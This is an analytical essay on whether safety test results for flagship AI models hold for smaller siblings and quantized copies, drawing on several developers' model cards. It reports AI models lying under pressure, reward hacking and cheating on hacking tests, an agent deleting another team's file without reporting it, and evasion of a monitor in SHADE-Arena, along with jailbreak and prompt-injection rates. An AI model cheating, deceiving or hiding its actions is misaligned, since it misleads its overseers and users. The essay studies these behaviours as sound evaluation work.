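Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 with a joint system card, are the same model, but Fable has extra restrictions. Anthropic therefore has to measure the weights' capabilities only once. A hacking score obtained with the restrictions off describes Mythos and is a rough upper limit for Fable. Safeguard results for one version don't apply to the other. Results from behavior tests carry over in part, because the same weights should deceive or cheat at about the same rate under either name unless one of Fable's filters passes the conversation to another model.

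A joint card therefore has to include the configuration used for each result. A low score on a biology test could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that Fable's filter blocked the questions. Anyone using the score to judge Mythos would need to know which.

### xAI's repeated benchmarks

On July 17, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had released its flagship model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety tests, as it had with earlier versions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20. Cards for two cheaper models followed within a month, and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists almost the same tests as the flagship's.

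| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving laboratory problems) | 60% | 54.5% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 47% | 39.0% |
| WMDP biology (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 87% | 85.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 83% | 77.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 79% | 81.4% |
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 43% | 30.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks carried out with tools) | 14% | 8% |
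| MASK (lying under pressure) | 43% | 47% |
| Political bias (0 is none, 1 is significant) | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The figures are for Grok 4 as xAI serves it to developers, and for Fast with reasoning switched on.

xAI concludes that Fast's dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both harmful and legitimate uses, remain below Grok 4's. That holds for five of the six tests of knowledge and hacking, and the exception, WMDP cybersecurity, is a matter of two points. But a model can be weaker than Grok 4 and still know a lot. Human experts score 22.1% on the virology test and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, according to the Grok 4 card, and Fast beats them on both, though only just on the second.

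The results on behavior are less reassuring. Fast's political-bias score is more than twice Grok 4's, and it rises to 0.89 with reasoning switched off. On MASK, Fast lied in 47% of cases with reasoning and 63% without. The models in the published comparison differ in their prompts as well as their weights, which may explain some of the gap. xAI included an instruction to be honest in Grok 4's standing prompt but not in Fast's. When xAI added a few lines about truthfulness to Fast's prompt, its lying rate fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without.

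The way a company serves a model can affect its test score as much as the choice of model does. Grok 4 scored 71% on the virology test in xAI's consumer product and 60% through the developer interface. That difference is twice the one between Grok 4 and Fast in the table.

For some risks, xAI relied on its assessments of the flagship, writing that the autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risk assessments for Fast are unchanged from Grok 4's. For hacking, there were test results to support this. Outside testers had found that Grok 4 fell short of a human professional at carrying out complete attacks, and Fast did worse than Grok 4 on CyBench. For radiological and nuclear risks, xAI states in the Grok 4 card that it didn't evaluate the model's capabilities, and argues that the risk is low because governments restrict the information and control the materials. That argument may be right,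 and it applies equally well to Fast, but someone who reads only Fast's card might think that xAI had tested for these risks.

xAI tested a specialist model in much the same way. It built Grok Code Fast 1 for programming, and could have argued that a coding tool needs no biology tests. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) instead follows the approach of the Grok 4 card, covering abuse, unwanted tendencies and dual-use capabilities, and notes that people can use the model for general chat. For the first two groups of tests xAI used the final version of the weights, whereas all of its results for Grok 4 Fast come from a near-final one.

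These smaller models got nearly the same tests as the flagship, but xAI's list was short and largely automated, so repeating it took little work. The Fast card mentions no outside testers. The list has since grown. xAI's card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, has four sections on hacking tests and at least five on biology and chemistry, and repeating those tests for every other version would take more work.

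### Google's full and borrowed assessments

In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they came from. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeated the policy in May, when people could already use the preview, and added that the next report would come after the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

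The Fortune article also covered GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI declined to publish a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Six months later, Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 in almost the same words but still published a 39-page safety report, so the label evidently leaves developers a lot of freedom in what they publish.

Google has kept publishing model cards for individual versions. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has separate entries for the mid-priced Flash models, the cheaper Flash-Lite models, and versions for images, audio and robots. It also has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, whereas OpenAI's comparable o3-pro had no card.

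Many of these cards depend on others, however. To find the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go to the 3.7 Flash card, which points to 3.6, then to 3.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers the reader to Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) to Gemini 3 Pro, the fifth step. For the smallest tier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refers directly to the Gemini 3 Pro card for how Google evaluated safety. Reusing a description of methods does little harm, but reusing a result matters more. Google handled this differently across three Flash models released within seven weeks of one another.

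For the first, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google used results from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model that had reached none of the critical capability levels in its safety framework. These are the levels at which Google thinks a model could contribute to severe harm without further protections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) explains that Google chose 3.1 Pro because it was its most generally capable model. Google judged that Flash was not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers.

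The benchmark results on the same page make this hard to accept without more evidence. 3.6 Flash scored 49% on a test of long software tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6%. Google's framework includes the risk that a model will speed up AI research, to which skill in machine-learning engineering is surely relevant. Google acknowledges that Flash is strong at coding and agent work, but it reports no extra tests on AI research. It did run extra tests on hacking, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold in that area, and found that Flash stayed below the critical level.

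Gemini 3.7 Flash followed three weeks later, and this time Google assessed the model itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the assessment included expert red teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, studies of whether the model could manipulate human volunteers, and tests of stealth and AI research. Google also published a separate report. This is the clearest case among these developers of a cheaper model getting the kind of assessment usually reserved for flagships.

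Some of the experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios, a result that benchmarks could have missed. The average results were modest, though, and certain details came out only with expert steering. Google therefore put 3.7 Flash at the alert threshold for such weapons, as well as for hacking, but below the critical levels. When Google reused another model's verdict for 3.6 Flash, it had mentioned only the hacking alert. 3.6 Flash might also have reached the weapons alert if the same experts had tested it.

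Google doesn't say why it tested 3.7 Flash in full. The model was much better than 3.6 Flash at long software tasks (65.3% against 48.6%), which may have been reason enough. Google's framework had also changed in April 2026, two months after the card for 3.1 Pro, so the older results may no longer have covered everything Google wanted to check.

For 3.8 Flash, released 20 days after 3.7, Google again relied on an earlier model's test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that Google's assessments found no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas, and that 3.8 is therefore unlikely to reach any of the levels. Relying on earlier results is easier to justify here than it was for 3.6, because Google built 3.8 Flash from 3.7 Flash, which it had just examined thoroughly. But Google gives no scores from the comparison, so outsiders can't check that the differences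 were small.

In Google's automated tests, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 on safety in languages other than English. In July, Google had reported a 5.45-point improvement on this measure for 3.6 Flash, so the new model may have lost most of that gain, though Google warns that figures from different model cards aren't directly comparable. Google reports only the differences, not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether failures were rare or common to begin with. Google's staff reviewed the failures and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, and its internal red teams found content safety similar or better overall.

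### The Gemini 4 models

Google published far more for its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is over 90 pages long and has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, on deliberate underperformance in tests, and on cheating. None of these subjects has a section in the 3.8 Flash card. The timing was also better than in 2025. The report is dated October 2026, and Argon's card is dated October 13, the day Google opened the model to everyone, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

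Google released three sibling models in November. Carbon became available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), Hydrogen on November 12, and Neon on November 18. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as a fast and economical model for everyday tasks. The October report predates all three releases and names only Argon in its title, so judging the safety of the sibling models requires either separate tests or an argument that Argon's results apply to them.

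For Neon, a lower price isn't enough to support that argument, because a cheaper model isn't always a weaker one. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on an index of general ability, one more than Carbon, although Neon's price per token is 25% lower. Only models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked higher, so no other Google model, including Argon, outranked Neon. The lead over Carbon is small, and a general index is weak evidence of skill with pathogens. Still, Google would need to compare the models in each dangerous area before treating Argon's results as an upper limit for Neon.

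### Open-weight families

Google publishes fewer separate cards for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Google DeepMind's index has one entry for Gemma 3 and one for Gemma 4, although each name covers models of several sizes. The 4-bit copies of Gemma 3 have no entry of their own, but versions that Google adapted for a new purpose, such as FunctionGemma, EmbeddingGemma and CodeGemma, usually do. Google thus seems to treat a version with a new purpose as a new model, and a lower-precision copy as the same model in another format. This doesn't show that Google left the compressed copies untested, because a shared card can include results for each size. But someone who downloads a compressed copy has no safety document specifically about it.

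The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published tests of dangerous capabilities at seven developers. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "None" for DeepSeek's R1 under biology and chemistry. Users of the small models distilled from R1 therefore had no published R1 results in those areas to apply to their models, even if they assumed that a smaller model is less dangerous.

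### What outside comparisons count

The Future of Life Institute's table, from July 2025, covers one model for each company. For Anthropic this is Claude Opus 4, with more than ten evaluations in biology and chemistry, including an uplift trial and expert red teaming. The entry describes Opus 4 fairly but would be a poor description of Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later without an uplift trial or expert red teaming. For Meta, the table covers Llama 4 Maverick but not Scout, the smaller model in the same family. The table can show how well a company tests a leading model, but readers can't use it to grade all of the company's models.

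Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, covers more models, 28 from nine developers. It also tends to favor flagships. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol but not Terra or Luna, and it has no Claude Haiku, though it does have a few smaller models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small. What a card represents also varies. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 get a card each even though they are the same weights, while GPT-5.6 gets only one, despite having three models that differ in capability.

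Such choices can make a company look better or worse than it should. Someone who judges OpenAI by Sol sees outside evaluations and long investigations that the other models in its family didn't get. For Google, the set includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash but not 3.7 Flash. Google's experts examined 3.7 Flash in full, while the conclusion about 3.8 Flash was carried over from another model.

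## When does a flagship's result hold for a smaller sibling?

Developers save the most work when they can test only the flagship and apply the result to its siblings. Using one variant's result as evidence about another is called carry-over. The usual argument is that if the flagship can't do something dangerous even when experts try hard to make it, and a sibling is less capable, the sibling can't do it either.

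OpenAI used this argument for GPT-5.6. To reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, a model would have to build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI ruled this out for Sol and extended the result to Terra and Luna, which are smaller and score lower than Sol on hacking tests that are cheaper to run.

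There is more to recommend this than the saving. A developer that splits a fixed budget three ways gets three shallow searches, and a shallow search can easily miss a dangerous ability. If it spends everything on the strongest model and still finds nothing, that may be better evidence about Luna than a quick test of Luna itself. With *c* for capability and *T* for the danger threshold, the reasoning is:

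*c*(sibling) ≤ *c*(flagship) < *T*, so *c*(sibling) < *T*

For a flagship's result to hold for a smaller sibling, three things must be true. The flagship must be the more capable model in the area being tested. The testers must have drawn out its abilities as fully as an attacker could draw out the sibling's. And the cheap tests that rank the models must measure the same skill as the expensive test. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect if the flagship falls far short of the threshold, because the conclusion then fails only if the sibling beats the flagship by more than that margin.

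### Is the flagship the most capable model?

OpenAI has good evidence that Sol, the flagship, is better at hacking than its smaller siblings, Terra and Luna. Sol solved 96.7% of the capture-the-flag puzzles. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The pattern was similar on ExploitGym's 869 challenges, where Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and Luna about as well as GPT-5.4.

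The comparison with GPT-5.5 is useful because there is some evidence of how that model does at long, resource-intensive work. Sol used a memory flaw to gain partial control of a program, whereas GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash it with the same flaw. Sol is therefore ahead of GPT-5.5 on both the shorter tests and the long one, and Terra looks much like GPT-5.5 on the shorter ones. This comparison supports the rule-out better than model size does, though OpenAI doesn't make the argument in the card.

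The ranking is less consistent in biology. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, and Sol scored highest of the three siblings on three of them. Terra scored highest on the fourth, with 84.1% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down.

Terra's lead is weak evidence that it knows more than Sol. A score near 84% on 60 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. OpenAI also counts refusals and evasive answers as correct to avoid underestimating a model, and this raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. A model could therefore have the highest score partly because it refuses more often. Still, anyone choosing a model for deeper testing from this result alone would have picked Terra.

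The three design tasks for the Critical level give a stronger reason for doubt, because general progress hardly shows up in them.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the protein that binds | 3.5% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 30% |
| Design DNA that binds | 12.8% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 90% |
| Predict virus-shell packaging | Not reported | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |

GPT-5.4 beat its successor on the protein task, and GPT-5.5 and Sol practically tied on the DNA and virus-shell tasks. If models a generation apart don't rank in a clear order, Terra's lower general ability is little help in predicting its score. This uncertainty matters mainly for the virus-shell task, because Terra would need about four times Sol's score to reach the protein threshold and more than six times Sol's score to reach the DNA threshold.

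Anthropic's smaller models also sometimes outscore its larger ones. On the hardest part of a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past a supplier's screening, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and the larger Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42, although Anthropic notes that Haiku still didn't pass reliably. Haiku's ranking can also depend on whether extended thinking is on, as it did in SHADE-Arena, where a model must finish an ordinary task and a harmful hidden one without alerting a monitor. With extended thinking off, Haiku did worse than other recent Claude models, but with it on, Haiku did better than some of them.

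### Did the testers try hard enough?

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, which makes it harder to apply Sol's results to Terra. If elicitation, the process of drawing out what a model can do, missed part of Sol's ability, Terra could be weaker than Sol and still be more capable than Sol's measured score indicates. The hacking rule-out is fairly well protected against this because OpenAI gave Sol a lot of computing power and had people supervise and redirect its work.

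Price complicates the comparison, because an attacker with a fixed budget can run a cheap model more often. Suppose that a flagship succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts, while a sibling costing a tenth as much succeeds in 1%. For the price of one flagship attempt, the attacker gets ten sibling attempts, and the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The weaker model is then the better buy, so a rule-out should compare models at equal cost as well as attempt by attempt. This probably doesn't change the answer for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI found that Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved deep work and how to turn a crash into something useful. Sol already had plenty of leads, so more attempts from a model with worse judgment wouldn't help much.

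### Do the cheap tests measure the same skill?

OpenAI built its long hacking test because puzzles don't capture some of what real attackers do, such as choosing where to look, making tools for a particular target and discarding misleading crashes. But it uses puzzles, along with other shorter tests, to rank Terra and Luna below Sol. A sibling could be worse at puzzles and better at judgment. That seems unlikely for models in one family, and the GPT-5.5 comparison is evidence against it, but OpenAI reports no direct evidence on Terra or Luna.

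Cheating can also distort a ranking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. They cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing software's files. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

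Each model made only one attempt per task and instruction, so the figures for individual models are rough. But there was enough cheating overall to affect whether a flagship's result holds for its sibling. If the flagship cheats more, it may look more capable than it is, and the gap that justified skipping the sibling's test may not exist. OpenAI's puzzles are public, so solutions may be online. A developer who ranks siblings on puzzles like these should read the successful attempts before trusting the ranking.

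### Why the argument works in only one direction

When the flagship crosses the danger threshold, its result doesn't show whether the sibling does too, because the sibling could be almost as capable as the flagship or far below the threshold. OpenAI couldn't infer from Sol's High rating in cybersecurity that Luna was also High, and it found out by testing Luna.

A developer can still assume the worst and give the sibling all the flagship's protections. If the assumption is wrong, the protections will needlessly block some legitimate users. Giving the sibling lighter protections, as OpenAI did with Luna, requires evidence about the sibling itself.

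If a smaller model reaches a threshold, the flagship must have reached it too, provided the models are ranked correctly by capability. A developer that tests a small model first could therefore treat a high score as an early warning about the larger one.

None of this reasoning applies to propensities, because a less capable model is not necessarily less inclined to misbehave. A model must be skilled to break into a bank, but even a weak one can delete the wrong file or agree with a user's delusion. If Luna is less capable than Sol, we can infer which harms it is unable to cause, but we can't predict how it will behave when it is able to cause harm.

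### How the GPT-5.6 siblings compare on behavior

The GPT-5.6 scores make this easy to see. In all four tests below, a higher score is safer.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a user's files alone | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding disallowed gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Resisting instructions hidden in search and function results | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

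In the first two tests, the models' results follow the order of capability. In the self-harm conversations the flagship did worst, and in the prompt-injection test the middle model did best. Someone who saw only Sol's results couldn't tell whether Terra would do better or worse.

Some of these gaps may be noise. The 0.02 gap between Sol and Terra on files is too small to mean much, since distinguishing it from chance would take about 3,000 tasks per model. The 0.10 gap between Sol and Luna would take about 135. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but the larger gap is more believable. Sol and Luna are too close on prompt injection to rank with any confidence.

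The July gap of 0.091 between Sol and Terra on self-harm is probably real, because when OpenAI repeated this kind of test in August, it found a smaller gap of 0.066 between two other models statistically significant. It would therefore have been a mistake to clear Sol based on Terra's score.

The published gore scores for these three models and four older ones all fit a set of 65 prompts, which would mean that Sol gave 46 acceptable answers, Terra 39 and Luna 38. Two equally safe models would differ by seven or more answers about one time in five, so Sol's lead could easily be luck. Sol's drop from GPT-5.5's score of 0.800 could also be chance, but Terra's and Luna's drops are too large for that. A developer that had tested only Sol could have dismissed the decline as noise and missed the clearer declines in Terra and Luna.

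Terra scored at least as well as Sol in every category of disallowed content except gore, out of eight tested. Most of the differences are tiny. In the extremism category, for example, the scores of 0.962 and 0.981 seem to reflect two failures and one failure, respectively.

Larger models seem to have an advantage where safe behavior takes skill. For example, to leave a user's files alone, a model has to notice that the user has changed something and work around it. OpenAI reports that larger models also tend to make fewer factual errors. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, the siblings scored 60.5, 57.7 and 55.7, from largest to smallest. In such cases the flagship's score is likely to be the best in the family, so using it for a sibling would make the sibling look safer than it is.

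### Haiku 4.5 and its larger relatives

Smaller models can behave better than larger ones, and Haiku 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic had another model, Sonnet 4.5, try to draw out bad behavior by inventing situations, playing the user and supplying fake tool results. Sonnet 4.5 then graded 830 of the transcripts for traits such as deception, flattery and cooperation with terrorists. Haiku 4.5's overall score for misaligned behavior was slightly lower than Sonnet 4.5's and lower than that of Opus 4.1, the largest of the three.

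Anthropic isn't confident about the small difference between Haiku and Sonnet, and it is right to be cautious. About 9% of Haiku's transcripts contained explicit suspicion of a test, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Haiku's improvement over Opus is harder to dismiss, although its higher test awareness affects that comparison too.

The coding tests gave mixed results. Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the work, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

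| Rate of reward hacking | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that tempt models to cheat | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 23% | 20% | 45% |

Haiku cheated more than Sonnet on the first set and much less on the second, though an instruction not to cheat nearly eliminated the difference on the second set. The two models cheat at about the same rate on average across Anthropic's tests, but that average would be a poor guide for a customer whose work resembles only one of these sets.

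Anthropic argued that Haiku's awareness of tests was very unlikely to be hiding urgent problems, partly because a study of the internal workings of "the similar Claude Sonnet 4.5" had been encouraging and Sonnet had behaved well in use. This argument relies on the similarity between the models, so it doesn't depend on Haiku being weaker. It is a reasonable way to judge how likely a serious hidden problem is, especially if the two models were trained in much the same way, but the coding results show that it can't be used to predict particular rates.

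### Does cheating depend on capability?

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models from different companies cheated in hacking tests, either by going outside the task or by doing something the rules banned. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The OpenAI models became more capable with each release, but their cheating rate didn't rise or fall steadily.

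CyberScoop reported that the institute found no relationship between cheating and capability. The institute itself, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, made the more cautious claim that training techniques substantially shape the behavior, "and not just raw capability". That claim fits the evidence better, since the study covered only five models and most of the differences between them could be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives different figures for the institute's hacking tests, 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, which reverse the two models' order.

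A developer also can't find out just by asking the smaller model whether the flagship's result holds for it. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers more models. Its cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

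Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because Neon also belongs to a newer generation and Google may have changed its training in many ways. Models from the same generation make a fairer comparison. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Neon's fast and economical sibling, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol cheated at nearly the same rate, 0.8% and 1.1% respectively.

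On this test, the flagship's result would therefore have been a good estimate of its smaller sibling's in that OpenAI pair, but using Neon's result for Hydrogen would have hidden a large difference. Nobody could have known this without testing both models in each pair.

### Are smaller models easier to jailbreak?

Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, was slightly easier to break than GPT-6.2 Astra in both categories, at 2.3% versus 1.4% for chemical weapons and 3.3% versus 2.9% for biological weapons. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, however, OpenAI's middle model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest of 24 models to break, at 0.3% of attempts. The newest flagship came out a day after the contest opened and may not have taken part, so this result doesn't show that Terra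 is harder to break than the flagship.

Large models have no clear advantage in two other rankings. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a security vendor, score resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three Claude models compared, scored 94.61, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 92.00 and Sonnet 5.5 at 91.78. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, an index based on European legal requirements that covers more than safety, gives GPT-5.4 a 75 and GPT-5.4 Mini a 74, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro gets a 70 and its smaller V4 Flash a 71. The gap is much larger between Grok 4.20, at 71, and its multi-agent version, at 60, so how a company runs a model may matter more than the model's size tier.

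The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, could become a better tool for comparing siblings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common techniques for getting past refusals. A model earns points for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. Refusals count for more, but a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis also plots the results against its measure of general ability, so readers can look for a relationship between the two.

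The index has two limits when used to compare siblings. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, and leaves out deception and other behavior that varied between siblings in the tests above. It also tests closed models through their developers' own services, but open-weight models without safety classifiers. If two closed siblings have different filters, as Sol and Luna do, a gap between their results could come from the filters or from the models.

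None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because siblings can differ in their training data, safety training and filters as well as in the number of weights. To do so, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same safety training, then attack each with equal effort. They would have to develop attacks separately for each model, because attacks developed against the largest might fail on a smaller one for reasons unrelated to its safety. The commercial results show only that a flagship isn't always the hardest model in its family to break.

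### Safeguards can reverse the order

In a test where the models operated a computer and met malicious instructions in files and on websites, Haiku 4.5 stopped fewer attacks than Sonnet 4.5 without safety classifiers (72.2% versus 78.0%) but more once Anthropic added them (92.4% versus 82.6%). Predicting one model's score with classifiers from the other's would have underestimated Haiku or overestimated Sonnet by about 10 points.

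The same instructions can affect siblings differently. Anthropic revised the standing instructions for its coding tool to make Haiku refuse more malicious requests and fewer legitimate ones. Haiku's refusals of malicious requests rose from 96.33% to 99.17%, while Sonnet's fell from 96.73% to 95.51%. These changes are small, given only 49 malicious prompts, and Anthropic considered Sonnet's acceptable. They are still a reason to test a shared safeguard on each model that uses it.

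### What would justify carry-over?

The evidence a developer needs depends on which result it wants to reuse.

| Result for the flagship | What it suggests about the sibling | Evidence needed before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls short of a dangerous capability | Probably falls short too | Lower sibling scores on several tests of the same skill, at equal cost and with refusals and cheating accounted for |
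| Reaches a dangerous capability | Could fall on either side | The same test on the sibling, or the flagship's full protections |
| Behaves well | Likely to be similar only if the training was | The same automatic tests on the sibling, with a closer look at any large gap |
| Resists jailbreaks with its filters on | Little, unless the filters are the same | The best known attacks, replayed and adapted against the sibling's complete system |

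By this standard, OpenAI's cybersecurity rule-out for Terra and Luna is acceptable, though a small extra test would strengthen it. OpenAI could give Terra the leads on which Sol got furthest and see whether it takes any of them further. This would test whether Terra has the judgment that Sol lacked, without repeating days of searching.

A rule-out also needs rechecking when the models change. GPT-6.1 Terra now matches Astra on some office work, so being smaller and cheaper no longer shows that it is less capable. OpenAI would need to compare the two models again on hacking and biology before using any rule-out for Astra to clear Terra.

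## Does quantization make a model less safe?

A quantized copy is more closely related to the original than a smaller sibling is, because it starts from the same finished weights. For small open models, the evidence supports treating a safety test of the original as a test of the copy fairly well at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, whether the test result carries over depends on the model and on exactly how it was compressed. Many 4-bit copies refuse harmful requests about as often as their originals and some refuse more often, but a few stop refusing most of them while scoring just as well on tests of quality. Damage is common below 4 bits.

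### How quantization works

A model's weights are usually 16-bit numbers. To quantize them, a program chooses a step size *s* for a group of weights and replaces each weight *w* with the nearest whole number of steps:

*w* ≈ *s* · round(*w*/*s*)

The compressed file stores the whole numbers, plus one step size for the group. Suppose these whole numbers range from −7 to 7 at 4 bits and from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, and the largest weight in the group is 0.70. The step size is then 0.70/7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70/127 ≈ 0.0055 at 8 bits.

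| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 8 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −56 | −0.309 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.121 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.039 |

The rounding error can be up to half a step, so the largest possible error is about 18 times as large at 4 bits as at 8. A single large weight also makes the rounding coarser for its neighbors. If this group included a weight of 2.10, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.30, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero.

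Programs limit this problem by dividing the weights into small groups, often of 64, each with its own step size. The step sizes also take up space, so the 4-bit formats listed in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) use between 4.25 and 5.00 bits per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to 4.5 gigabytes.

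The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest step. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, first run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to find which errors would do the most harm. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far. As tianpan.co's *The Quantization Quality Cliff* (2026) describes, AWQ finds the channels that matter most and scales them up before rounding so they lose less precision.

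GGUF is a file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports several precisions, with names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the number after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight.

All of these methods compress a model after training. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. This usually preserves more of the model's ability but takes more compute. Because it involves further training, it can also change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to rounding.

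### Eight bits, four bits and fewer

Three studies measured how safety changes as the number of bits falls. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models of up to about 7 billion weights. The tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) focused on bias. They gave three models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups, without enough information to answer them. The right answer was always "unknown", and any other choice suggested that the model was guessing from a stereotype. They asked each question five times at each of five precisions.

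*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four compression methods on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. One of them, AQLM, replaces small groups of weights with entries from a shared table and then fine-tunes the result.

| Measure | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar: largest change in refusals among GGUF copies, in percentage points | 2.6 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
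| Rath and Maliakkal: questions that began to draw stereotyped answers | 0.1–0.9% | 2.2–5.6% | 6.0–21.1% | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues: harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 2 with AQLM (0.3% before compression) | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |

In all three rows, the damage grows faster below 4 bits. The 8-bit results are close to the original model's in the first two rows, and Kaya found no statistically significant change in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of tests.

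Rounding is probably not the main reason the success rate rose from 0.3% to 17.1% in the AQLM row. If it were, the 4-bit copy should have been much worse than the 8-bit copy, because its rounding is much coarser, but its success rate was only 1.4 points higher. AQLM also includes fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless.

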